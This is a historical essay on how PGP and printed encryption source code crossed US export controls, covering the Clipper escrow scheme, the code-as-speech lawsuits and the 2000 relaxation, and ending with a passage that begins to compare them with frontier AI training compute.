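Officials still had some control over encryption built into commercial products, because the American companies that dominated the software market needed foreign sales and had to follow the export rules to get them. This mattered because, as Diffie and Landau stress, security works best when designers include it from the beginning. Programmers working alone with nothing to sell had much less to lose, and in 1991 one of them, Philip Zimmermann, combined the published methods in a free program called PGP.

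## How PGP and printed source code crossed the border

Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in the first half of 1991. On 5 June he sent it to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen, to put online. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls that Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists around the world could reach. Goen posted it to many bulletin boards, which home users dialled into by telephone, and to a newsgroup on Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups.

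Each computer on Usenet passed new messages on to its neighbours, so a posting reached every site that carried the newsgroup, including sites abroad, without anyone choosing to send it there. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the message "US only". The mark was only advice to readers, though Zimmermann thought it controlled where the message went. Zimmermann's *Pretty Good Privacy* (1991), a listing of the program from the same month, carries a similar label, "Distribution in USA only".

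Sending PGP abroad required a State Department licence, but posting it on an American computer for Americans was legal. No court had decided whether a person "exported" a program by posting it on a network that automatically carried it abroad. Nobody has documented who received the first foreign copy, and the Usenet posting had no named recipient or end use for a licence officer to examine.

### Versions assembled abroad

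A patent dispute soon moved much of the work on PGP out of the United States. Public Key Partners, which held the American patent on RSA, threatened to sue Zimmermann if he distributed PGP again. The patent did not apply elsewhere, so programmers in Europe and New Zealand wrote the next version. Lankester (1992) reports in *PGP 2.0 Announcement* that he released it in Amsterdam on 3 September 1992, while Peter Gutmann released it in New Zealand. The new version's main cipher, IDEA, came from Zurich and replaced one Zimmermann had designed. A French team wrote the compression routines.

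American export law did not cover encryption that foreigners wrote in their own countries, and Americans could legally import it. Zimmermann's own part was less clearly legal, because Lankester credits him with "design guidance", which may have counted as technical information and so also needed an export licence. Prosecutors never charged anyone over it.

In May 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a free version of PGP for Americans that settled the patent problem. MIT also tried to keep the program in the country. According to the *PGP FAQ*, users had to answer yes-or-no questions, including whether they intended to export PGP, before they learned which directory held the files. MIT's computer could refuse a connection that it could not trace to the United States, but it could not stop someone who downloaded PGP there from sending it abroad.

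In September 1994 Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, released an international version of PGP built from MIT's source code. Schumacher (1994) writes in *Pretty Good Privacy version 2.6.i* that the code "was exported illegally from the USA", but does not say who exported it. He restored Zimmermann's original RSA routines, which were faster than the ones MIT had licensed, and changed a handful of other lines. A programmer could still build a file byte-for-byte identical to MIT's by changing one setting.

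Schumacher argued that once the code was abroad, anyone could use it legally, though no court confirmed this. American rules were also written to cover re-exports, but American officials had little practical power over a Norwegian giving away a free program. The result was two nearly identical editions. Americans could not legally export MIT's, and the patent made it illegal for them to use Schumacher's at home.

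MIT's Macintosh program was exported legally after someone removed all the PGP code, according to *Pretty Good Privacy*, a web page by the maker of another unofficial version. Programmers abroad could then add the encryption back. Schumacher's archive at the University of Oslo, PGPi, eventually listed mirror sites (copies of the archive) in at least 14 other countries, including Brazil, Hungary and South Korea.

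### The investigation of Zimmermann

Zimmermann says the US Customs Service took an interest in him shortly after the release of PGP 2.0. A federal grand jury in San Jose, California, considered the case for more than a year. The IEEE newsletter report *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) says he faced a possible felony charge and maintained throughout that he had not put the software on the Internet himself. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, told the Irish Times that Zimmermann had given the program to friends and never intentionally exported it.

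On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors ended the three-year investigation. *News Release* (Dubois, 1996) reproduces the letter in which they said that Zimmermann would not be prosecuted for the posting to Usenet in June 1991. A second statement extended the decision to "any individuals", and Dubois confirmed that a second person had been under investigation. The prosecutors gave no reasons for the decision.

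The explanations offered for why the government did not prosecute Zimmermann are all guesses. Dubois suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law. He also suggested that the government might have feared a judge would rule that posting a program on an American computer was not an export, or would strike down the export law. Diffie and Landau point instead to MIT Press, which had printed PGP's source code as a book in 1995 without any challenge from the government. The book could not have made a posting from 1991 legal, but it would have made a prosecution awkward to explain to a jury.

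The decision set no precedent because prosecutors made it, not a court. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, stressed that the law had not changed. In The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, he advised anyone planning to offer encryption over the Internet to "check with the State Department first". Dubois also warned readers that exporting cryptographic software was still illegal.

### Karn's textbook and diskette

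The government had already had trouble deciding how to treat encryption code on paper. The arms rules exempted some published technical information, but in November 1993 a State Department official wrote that these exemptions did not apply to "cryptographic software and source code". Johnson (1994), who had received the letter, argued in *Crypto Controls in the USA* that many textbooks contained source code and the rules treated showing controlled information to a foreigner as an export, so ordinary libraries and bookshops had "munitions" on their shelves.

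Philip Karn, a network engineer at the telecommunications company Qualcomm, tested the export rules in 1994 by asking the State Department to rule on the first edition of Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which printed complete programs for several strong ciphers. The department replied that the book could leave the country freely. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same programs. *Boosting cryptography's role in security* (Peterson, 1996) reports that the department called the diskette a "defense article", its term for an item on the Munitions List, and required a licence.

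The department's reason, given in its letter to Karn, was that the diskette held each program in a separate file, which a user could easily turn into a working program. A reader of the book had to type the listings in first, but it took only one patient typist abroad to do that.

The distinction between print and disk therefore amounted to a little labour. Typing in a program the size of PGP took much longer than typing in a few textbook listings, but a scanner with optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns a picture of a page into editable text, could replace most of the typing.

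### MIT Press and the Bremen students

Robert Prior, an editor at MIT Press, told a court in *Declaration of Robert V. Prior* that he met Zimmermann at a computer conference in mid-1994 and discussed a book with him. *PGP: Source Code and Internals* appeared in March 1995 at $55. In his preface (1995), Zimmermann admitted that the book was mainly "boring source code" and said it was printed for reasons of civil liberties. Diffie and Landau note that the publisher used a typeface designed for easy scanning.

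According to a sworn declaration by Zimmermann, MIT Press had asked the State Department in January 1995 to confirm that the book did not need an arms licence. It did not wait for an answer. The foreword warned buyers that the department had not confirmed this and that the book might not be exportable. The ruling on Karn's textbook suggested that the book was exportable, but Karn's was a different kind of book, in which the programs were an appendix to several hundred pages of explanation.

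Foreign booksellers sold the book of PGP source code anyway. Michael Hortmann, who taught mathematics at the University of Bremen in Germany, had his students scan all of it by September 1995, which produced about 150 megabytes of images. *new source of PGP sourcecode* describes his plan to run OCR on the images, correct most errors with semi-automatic editing and catch the rest with the compiler, the program that turns source code into a working program.

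A compiler catches many scanning errors. If OCR misreads a letter in a procedure's name, the compiler finds no procedure of that name and stops. But if OCR reads a 3 as an 8 in one of a cipher's tables, the program may compile normally and encrypt incorrectly, so someone has to check the tables against the printed page.

Hortmann intended to keep every image, editing script and intermediate file so that he could prove the code had come from the book and not from an illegal download. The finished file itself would not show how it had crossed the border. He was still unsure whether German law let him publish the result, and said he would publish it only once he was convinced it did. The version of PGP that people outside the United States went on using, 2.6.3i, came from the illegally exported MIT code, according to the *PGP FAQ*.

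### The PGP 5.0 books

By 1997 the rules for printed code were clearer. The Commerce Department had taken over export control of most civilian encryption, and its December 1996 rules exempted printed books containing encryption source code but still controlled the same code in electronic form. The department anticipated the loophole and reserved the option of controlling printed code that was easy to scan, but it never used that option.

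Zimmermann now had a company, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., which printed the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages and put them on sale in mid-June 1997. In The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, Schumacher describes how he and other activists bought a set and took it to Norway. He said neither Zimmermann nor the company had any part in the scanning.

The volunteers had to turn paper into a working program without receiving any electronic code from the United States. They did it in five steps:

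1. Scan each page as an image.
2. Run OCR to produce a text file.
3. Use a short program, printed in the books for the purpose, to check the text against error codes on the page.
4. Compare any page that failed with the paper original and correct it by hand.
5. Join the corrected files and compile them.

Hand correction took most of the labour. In *Re: New PGP signatures* (June 1997), Green appealed for proofreaders outside the United States. Each would take 100 pages, so 6,000 pages required 60 people. They needed a computer with a C compiler and the programming language Perl, but no scanner. *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (Financial Cryptography, 2008) quotes the project's own account, which gives more than 70 people and over 1,000 hours, or about ten minutes a page. In *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (1997), a volunteer writing as Antonomasia put the number of people at about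 80.

OCR had badly garbled some of the last pages, and others had not been scanned. In August volunteers took them to Hacking in Progress, an outdoor computer festival in the Netherlands. For about two days, up to 20 people at a time corrected files in groups of two or three and brought the finished ones back to a tent. They uploaded the complete source code at around three on Sunday morning, about eight weeks after the books had gone on sale. By five, only Sameer Parekh, who ran an American encryption company, was still awake and willing to download and compile it.

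### Why the pages were hard to correct

The books used checksums, short codes calculated from the characters on a line. A simple checksum might add up the letters' positions in the alphabet, so "cab" would give 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. If the scanner read it as "cob", the total would be 3 + 15 + 2 = 20, and the mismatch with the 6 printed beside it would tell the proofreader that the line contained an error. Real checksums use better formulas that also detect swapped letters.

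The checksums in the PGP 5.0 books also counted blank space, which caused much of the trouble. Programmers line up their code with tabs, and a tab moves the text to the next fixed column, usually every eight characters. If a line begins with the instruction "mov" and then a tab, the next word starts in column 9. Adding one to four spaces before the tab doesn't change how the line looks in print. Each of the five versions has a different checksum, though the compiler would usually have accepted any of them. Grant, Back and another contributor (1997) complained in *Comments on PGP5.0 OCR* that proofreaders could not see which version was right.

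OCR software was also designed for ordinary language. Antonomasia found that it changed "bn", part of a name in the code, into "ten", and sometimes capitalized a lowercase p. It misread the checksums too. A letter among the digits was easy to spot, but a misread checksum could look valid, leaving the proofreader to look for an error in a correct line. Programmers' comments, which explain the code but don't affect how the program runs, took up perhaps 30 percent of the proofreading effort. For part of the festival the volunteers worked without the printed pages because someone had mislaid them.

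Participants suggested ways of avoiding all this. One was to print the code as two-dimensional barcodes, which machines read far more reliably than letters. Another was to send the scanned text back to the United States, compare it with the original there, and export only a list of corrections. The contributor who proposed this wondered whether it was too simple and whether the government would object. Exporting corrections would also have weakened the group's claim that it had used only the books.

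The company improved the printing instead. For PGP 5.5, released a few months later, it printed each tab as a small triangle and the extra spaces in a run of spaces as tiny black triangles. It added curls to the underscore so that OCR would not mistake it for a blank. A separate volume explained how to set up the scanner and included a repair program tailored to the errors of one common OCR package.

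Schumacher and Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University converted the new books between Christmas 1997 and 5 January 1998. Ingmar Camphausen, who had proofread pages of version 5.0, was surprised at their speed and published Nijssen's explanation in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (1998). Their scanner fed itself 50 pages at a time and took a little under 30 seconds a page. They scanned about 10,000 pages, including some 3,000 that they discarded because the first settings gave poor results. Correcting 100 pages took between half an hour and four hours.

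In one 217-page section, Nijssen rescanned every page that contained an error. Most scanning errors do not recur in the same place, so the second scan left only 30 faulty pages, and further scans left six. Those six had lines with too little ink, and he corrected them by hand.

Scanning and correcting the 5,000 pages took roughly 100 hours. That was about eight times as fast as the work on version 5.0, which had relied on a festival. The Commerce Department's rules still treated the book and the disk differently, but by January 1998 two people with an office scanner could turn the printed code back into files in two weeks.

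### Three lawsuits over source code

Karn went to court over his diskette, and two other Americans brought similar cases. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and sued in February 1995. Zimmermann and Prior gave sworn declarations supporting him. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code but needed a licence to post the programs, the same distinction Karn had faced.

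All three relied on the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech. The table lists the main rulings.

| Case | Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | March 1996 | District court, Washington | Rejected his challenge. Assumed that source code was speech, but found that the rule did not aim at the ideas in it |
| Karn | January 1997 | D.C. Circuit (appeal) | Sent the case back because encryption had moved to the Commerce Department |
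| Bernstein | April 1996 | District court, San Francisco | Source code is speech |
| Bernstein | December 1996 | Same court | The arms-licensing rules for encryption software are unconstitutional |
| Bernstein | August 1997 | Same court | So are the Commerce Department's new rules |
| Bernstein | May 1999 | Ninth Circuit (appeal) | Agreed, by two judges to one |
| Bernstein | September 1999 | Ninth Circuit | Withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case |
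| Bernstein | October 2003 | District court | Dismissed the case because no live dispute remained |
| Junger | July 1998 | District court, Ohio | Upheld the rules, because encryption code mainly performs a function |
| Junger | April 2000 | Sixth Circuit (appeal) | The First Amendment protects source code. Sent the case back for a decision under new rules |

Bernstein's victories are the best evidence for the common claim that the courts "ruled that code is speech" and that this ended the export controls. The judges objected above all to the licensing procedure. American courts are especially hostile to a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before publishing, and allow it only with strict safeguards such as quick decisions and review by a judge. The encryption rules lacked these safeguards and gave officials wide discretion to refuse. Two of the three Ninth Circuit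 judges concluded that the government could not apply such a system to a scientist who wanted to publish source code.

But the withdrawn opinion binds no court. The larger panel never heard the case because the government loosened its rules in January 2000, which left little to dispute. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, and the district court dismissed the challenge in 2003 after government lawyers said they would not enforce those rules against what he was doing.

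The Sixth Circuit's opinion in Junger still stands. The court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not strike down the export rules. It said that code also makes a computer do something, and that the government may regulate this function if the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met that test. Both appeals courts were discussing source code, not finished programs or model weights.

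No final appellate ruling decided that export controls on encryption were unconstitutional. The lawsuits still affected the government, which had lost three times in San Francisco and once on appeal, and faced a rehearing it might also lose. The rulings don't show how much the lawsuits influenced the decision to loosen the rules.

### What the books added to leaked copies

The PGP books can look like a legal demonstration with little practical effect. Strong encryption had been available abroad since at least 1992, when Lankester and Gutmann released PGP 2.0. In the summer of 1997, while volunteers were still scanning the 12 volumes of PGP 5.0, the Irish Times reported that MIT's electronic copy had already appeared on a server in the Netherlands, presumably exported illegally. A Dutch Windows user could download it immediately to encrypt e-mail, without needing the books.

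This is largely right about people who only wanted to use the program. But MIT was distributing finished programs for Windows and the Macintosh, while the *PGP FAQ* says that the source code of 5.0 was available only in print. Without the source code, programmers could not adapt PGP to other computers or check it for hidden weaknesses. Mark Grant, who was among those who complained about the checksums, wrote in June 1997 that he could not modify the code until people had finished scanning it from the books.

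The printed books also gave the code a clean legal history. The licence for the scanned version, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc.'s *PGP International Freeware, Version 5.0 (Source Code Version)* (1997), allowed free non-commercial use only if the source code came directly from the company's printed books. Anyone who worked from a leaked electronic copy lacked this permission and could have faced a copyright claim wherever they lived. A university deciding whether to host PGP had reason to care about this, even if most private users did not. It is unknown how many institutions waited for the scanned version.

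The books helped software companies less. Their customers wanted finished products and regular updates, and it was impractical to print every new version and wait for volunteers abroad to type it back in. Parekh's firm, C2Net, hired programmers outside the United States to write its encryption there. According to Parekh, most American companies instead sold foreign customers a weakened product.

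## How the government tried to keep control, and why the rules fell in 2000

The weakened product that American companies sold abroad usually had a 40-bit key. Officials settled on that length in 1992, in what Diffie and Landau describe as a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. If a mass-market program used RSA's RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key, it could move to the Commerce Control List, and companies could then export it without a licence for each sale.

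### The 40-bit limit

Besides limiting key length, the State Department required that users be unable to alter the cipher or lengthen its key. If the program used a public key to send the secret one, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. The department checked each product by giving the maker a key and some test data and comparing the encrypted result with the correct answer. It listed these requirements in a newsletter rather than in the regulations, and could change them without asking for public comment.

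The National Research Council looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and thought the number was most likely a political compromise. Many people outside government distrusted any key length that officials approved, because they assumed the NSA would only allow the export of ciphers it could easily break. The Council pointed out that, by this reasoning, officials and buyers could never agree on a limit.

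Searching all 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible keys soon proved practical. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA took up a public challenge to read a mock order form protected by the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's web browser. About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutes found the key in 8 days, after trying a little more than half the possibilities. Together they tested roughly 800,000 keys a second, or at most about 7,000 per workstation. Doligez remarked that many people had access to that much computing power.

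The MIT student's $83,000 graphics computer needed the same 8 days in January 1996, so one machine had matched the French network within months.

Diffie and Landau write that an ordinary personal computer of 1992 could have broken a 40-bit message in about a month. That estimate looks too short. The computer would have had to test about 210,000 keys a second to search even half of them in a month, and by Schneier's figures a fast PC of that year could encrypt only 43,000 DES blocks a second.

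Breaking one message in 8 days doesn't much help an agency that wants to read messages in bulk. If every message has its own key, a computer like the student's can break about 46 a year, so reading a million a year would take some 22,000 of these computers, at a cost of $1.8 billion. The NSA could presumably build something much cheaper, but the cost would still grow with every message. Diffie and Landau therefore doubt that either side was happy with 40-bit keys. These keys were too weak to protect a company's product plans, but they would have badly obstructed interception if even a few percent of the world's traffic had used them.

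### The Clipper chip

Diffie and Landau think officials regarded the key-length limit as a stopgap. In early 1993 the government proposed something more permanent, a chip called Clipper for secure telephones. It offered users a much stronger cipher, SKIPJACK, whose 80-bit key had about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key. In return the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow.

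Froomkin (1996), in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a law journal article, sets out how the escrow worked:

1. The manufacturer burns a serial number and a unique key into each chip. NIST keeps one half of the key and the Treasury Department keeps the other.
2. When two Clipper telephones connect, their chips agree on a new key for that call.
3. Each chip encrypts the call's key with its own unique key, attaches its serial number, and encrypts the whole package again with a "family key" that every Clipper chip contains.
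4. The chips exchange these packages. Neither starts encrypting the conversation until it has received a valid one.
5. An FBI agent with a wiretap order records the call and opens the outer layer with a special device that holds the family key. The agent can now read the serial number.
6. The agent asks NIST and the Treasury for the two halves of that chip's key, joins them, recovers the key for the call and decrypts the recording.

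The agent could then also decrypt every later call on that telephone, including what the other person said. The telephone's owner could not get the key from the two agencies for any reason.

Clipper put encryption back into hardware, which officials could supervise. Nobody could send a chip over a telephone line, and the NSA kept its cipher, SKIPJACK, secret and made the chip tamper-resistant, so programmers could not copy the cipher in software. But Congress had not authorised the government to restrict ciphers at home, so people were free to use alternatives to Clipper. Officials hoped to win the market through government purchases. Bulk orders from federal agencies would lower the price of Clipper telephones, and companies that wanted secure calls with those agencies would buy them too.

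The public did not buy Clipper. People who wanted strong encryption could already get it without escrow. PGP was free, used a 128-bit key and left all the keys with its users. It encrypted e-mail, not telephone calls, but a firm could send its secrets by e-mail. Clipper's users would also have had to trust procedures that the government wrote without Congress and could change without notice. The Attorney General's procedures stated that they created no rights for the people whose calls the police intercepted. A foreign company had even less reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also showed that a weakness in the design let users evade the escrow.

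Capstone, a related chip for e-mail and files, did somewhat better because the Defense Department adopted a card containing it for a message system with a projected two million users. Other parts of government were less keen on escrow. *Strong Cryptography* (Reinhold 1999), a paper that argues against the controls, quotes an official memo on police radios. The memo says that forces were reluctant to buy escrowed models, which cost more and could cause gaps of up to ten seconds in reception.

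### From key escrow to key recovery

In August 1995 the administration offered a version without the chip. Companies could export software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved agents, who could be private firms, held copies of the keys.

This proposal met a real need, because a company that encrypts its files must be able to read them after the employee who knew the password leaves. But it also covered telephone calls and other messages, and few people need a spare key to a conversation that has ended.

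Froomkin lists conditions that would have made the software hard to sell. It had to block communication with unescrowed programs, which most of its users' correspondents had. Makers could not publish their source code, so outside experts could not check it for mistakes. Each escrow agent had to employ someone with a government security clearance. Even under these conditions, a determined government could find a buyer's key by trying every possibility.

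The administration tried again on 30 December 1996, when the Bureau of Export Administration published *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The rule moved most civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. Diffie and Landau report that the State Department's encryption staff moved to the Commerce Department with the job, so many people expected little real change. The Justice Department also gained a role in the process for the first time.

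In 1997 and 1998, companies could export DES products quite freely if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery". This was a new name for key escrow, adopted because the old name had acquired a bad reputation.

### What the controls still achieved

Escrow never caught on with private buyers, but the ordinary export rules kept slowing the spread of encryption worldwide. The National Research Council called this effect "nontrivial", partly because of sales. The rules had clearly cut foreign sales of American products with encryption, since this was the vendors' main complaint, and more than half of the world's sales in information technology came from the United States. Foreign firms had not filled the gap. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign maker, so customers who could not get it in an American product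 usually went without.

Most foreign encryption programs were separate products that people had to find, install and remember to use. In a survey of product literature, the Council found some dangerous designs, including one that accepted a one-character key, though it had no reason to think comparable American products were better. It also judged that large companies, whose purchases would determine how fast encryption spread, were unlikely to rely on free programs that no established firm supported.

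American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, Diffie and Landau note, and selling a stronger version at home would have made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Companies therefore had another reason, besides the expense of making two versions, to sell the weak one at home too.

Netscape made two versions of its browser. The one it sold in shops offered 128-bit keys, while the one it gave away online, which foreigners could also download, had 40-bit keys. Far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the Council expected many would not bother.

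The rules even held back software they were supposed to exempt. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of people logging in to a network, used DES for these checks and could also encrypt users' data. Programs that only checked identity were exempt, but to be safe, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the encryption code, including the part the identity checks needed.

Critics sometimes called the controls both futile and harmful. Reinhold argues that they could not work because anyone could download PGP, but he also blames them for delaying electronic commerce and keeping encryption out of operating systems. He cites an Economic Strategy Institute estimate that the restrictions would cost the American economy between $37 billion and $96 billion over five years. Both charges can be true, because controls that failed to stop determined users could still hold back everyone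 else's use of encryption.

### Export-grade keys in 2015

The 1992 limit of 512 bits on public keys caused trouble long after it had lapsed. When a browser contacts a website, the two computers first agree on a cipher that both support. In the 1990s many websites had to accept weak "export-grade" encryption so that foreign customers could connect. After 2000 hardly anyone needed this weak encryption, but much web software still contained the code for it.

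In March 2015 researchers, some of them from Doligez's old institute, INRIA, announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages so that the website supplied a 512-bit RSA key and a faulty browser accepted it. By 2015 the attacker could factor such a key within hours on rented computers and read the traffic.

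The Logjam attack, announced in May 2015, used the same trick against the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. Most of the work of breaking the exchange depended on a large prime number that many websites shared, so an attacker could do that work once and reuse the results against all of them.

Software makers responded by removing the old ciphers and refusing short keys. It is not known how much anyone had used the attacks before researchers found them. Both attacks worked against Americans as well as foreigners, fifteen years after the government stopped asking for weak keys.

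### The relaxation from 1996 to 2000

The government gave up its limits in stages. The table shows what firms could export without a licence for each sale.

| Date | What became easy to export | Main conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit RC2 or RC4 | Public keys of at most 512 bits |
| 1997 and 1998 | DES products | A promise to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise, and products of any strength for some industries | Strong products for most other foreign buyers still needed a licence |
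| January 2000 | Any key length to private buyers, and retail products to governments too | A technical review, and licences for other government sales |
| October 2000 | Any key length to any buyer in the European Union and eight other countries | Licences for most government sales elsewhere |

The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) dropped the demand for key-recovery plans before the two-year period had ended. Banks, insurers, health care providers, online merchants and foreign subsidiaries of American companies were among the buyers who could now have encryption of any strength. Diffie and Landau call the 56-bit concession "too little, too late", because customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits. Stronger ciphers cost no more to build or run, so it was hard to persuade anyone to accept weaker ones.

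American officials then tried to get other countries to control encryption as strictly as the United States did. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to lift controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control products with longer keys. But each government applied the agreement at its own discretion. Reinhold writes that Finland, Ireland, Canada and Germany soon came out in favor of liberal rules. Israel and South Africa, which also exported encryption, were not members.

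On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would largely abandon limits on key length. It would keep a technical review of each product before sale, reports after export, and a process for examining exports of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern" (White House, *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption*, 1999).

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which set out the detailed rules, took effect on 14 January. Companies had previously needed approval before selling to private buyers, but now they could sell 30 days after submitting a complete request for review, unless officials told them otherwise. They could also sell retail products, broadly those sold widely and not customised, to governments. Diffie and Landau give Windows NT with strong encryption as an example of a product freed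 from control, and a custom-designed telephone switch as one still controlled. National telephone and data networks were the main targets of American interception, so the NSA had most to lose from equipment that protected them. Sales to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained restricted.

Programmers who gave away source code got the easiest terms. They had to e-mail the Bureau a copy of the code or its web address by the time they posted it. They did not need a review, and posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. Under this rule, Zimmermann could have published PGP's source code in 1991 after sending one e-mail.

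In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, including the United States. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) announced matching terms on 17 July for exports to the EU and eight other countries, to keep American firms competitive. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2000) on 19 October, removed the 30-day wait for those countries and let their governments buy on the same terms as private customers.

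### Why the government gave way

Officials denied that anyone had forced them to change the rules. At the September 1999 announcement, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre objected to a news report that the White House had sacrificed national security to please the technology industry (White House, *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1999). He said the Defense Department had written the first draft of the policy, and he would not call the change a relaxation. The old rules set different limits for different countries, industries and key lengths, and he argued that this complexity led to mistakes and security risks.

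Some of this is believable. Hamre described his department as the largest single user of computer networks and said it needed strong encryption for its own protection. Diffie and Landau explain that the military also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies that could not export strong encryption had little reason to build it in. The Defense Department also kept the control it cared about most, the licence requirement for sales to foreign governments. When a reporter asked why that requirement remained, the Commerce Secretary mentioned foreign policy, and Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it." According to Diffie and Landau, the NSA approved both the January and the July changes, knowing they would make some traffic unreadable.

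Pressure from industry and Congress probably played a part. Members of Congress had been trying to loosen the rules since at least 1994, when Representative Maria Cantwell proposed moving mass-market encryption software to the Commerce list. By September 1999 a stronger bill, SAFE, had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a vote of the full House. Hamre told reporters that his department would ask the President to veto it, because it would abolish the technical reviews and the reports. If SAFE became law, it would also set rules that officials couldn't rewrite themselves, as they could with a regulation. Diffie and Landau conclude that the administration gave in on most of the substance to avoid losing control of the rules to Congress.

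McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, doubted that the bill was the whole explanation, since opponents in the Senate could block it and Clinton had threatened a veto. He considered Vice President Gore's presidential campaign, which needed support in Silicon Valley, as another explanation, but thought technology executives cared more about internet taxes and liability for the year-2000 bug. He also noticed that a bill the White House sent to Congress at the same time would let prosecutors use decrypted evidence without revealing how they decrypted it. Perhaps officials expected to read encrypted messages in other ways. Hamre and Attorney General Janet Reno both spoke of developing new tools, though neither would say what they were.

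Because anyone could copy encryption software, the export controls were likely to fall eventually, but that does not explain why they fell in 2000. Hobbyists had run DES on home computers since 1979 and PGP had been abroad since the early 1990s, yet the controls stayed in place for years afterward. They could no longer stop people who went looking for encryption, but they still slowed its spread to everyone else.

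Open-source software, whose source code is shared freely, threatened that remaining effect. Diffie and Landau point out that an open-source operating system could be exported without encryption, and programmers abroad could then add it far more easily than they could to a product with secret source code. Built-in encryption no longer had to come from a company that feared the export rules. The January 2000 rule cites open source as a reason for treating source code leniently. Still, most customers bought their software from large companies, and open source alone would not have required the government to free those companies' products.

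The lawsuits mattered mainly for source code. The government's defeats in the Bernstein case gave it a good reason to let programmers publish source code without a licence, but much less reason to lift export controls on the finished programs that companies sold.

European distrust grew after a 1999 report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a network through which the United States and its English-speaking allies intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies, and governments that had disagreed about encryption now wanted more of it. This shift directly explains the July 2000 change, which the White House presented as a response to the EU. It explains less of the September 1999 decision, because the EU did not lift its controls until nine months later, though officials may have expected this. Germany had promised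 in June 1999 to support exports of strong encryption, and in the January 2000 rule the American government promised to protect its exporters if the EU acted.

Internet commerce probably did the most to change opinion both inside and outside the government. When banks were nearly the only private customers for strong encryption, officials could exempt them and refuse almost everyone else. Then shops, manufacturers and their suppliers began exchanging orders and payments online, and each new group needed an exemption. By 1998 the list of exemptions was so long that, as Reinhold complained, it mainly left out everyday uses such as e-mail and telephone calls. Industry lobbying became harder to resist because the sales at stake were growing, and the SAFE bill forced a decision in 1999.

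### Whether software ended control

The claim that software ended export control is largely right about determined users. The major powers had never depended on American ciphers. Small companies and activist groups once had to buy an encryption machine, but by 1992 they could run PGP on an office computer. No later export rule could take that ability away, and the 40-bit limit and Clipper were not meant to, because they applied only to products people had not yet bought.

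The claim is much weaker for the general use of encryption, which the controls continued to slow for most of the 1990s. Strong programs were free and easy to copy, but most people used only the encryption that came with products from a few large American companies. The government could easily identify those companies and restrict their foreign sales. Officials could have kept restraining them after 2000, but with growing harm to American business and to the security of the government's own computers. They stopped because that harm had become too great, even though the rules still had some effect. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, judge that the controls prevented the widespread use of encryption for forty of their fifty years.

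The decision proved hard to reverse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea after several weeks. By then American companies had been free to sell strong encryption abroad for more than a year, and a new law could not have recalled the copies they had already sold.

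## Why frontier AI still needs scarce chips

A 1991 PC could encrypt a five-page message in about three-quarters of a second, so encrypting fifty a day used less than 0.05 percent of the machine's time. Frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, need far more computing than any single machine can supply, both for training and for serving users.

### Training and the chip-year

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every weight slightly to improve later predictions. For each token, the prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the adjustments takes roughly four more.

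Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the run took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, gives the same figure.

A chip-year, the work one chip does in a year, makes such numbers easier to picture:

chip-years = training FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation × seconds in a year)

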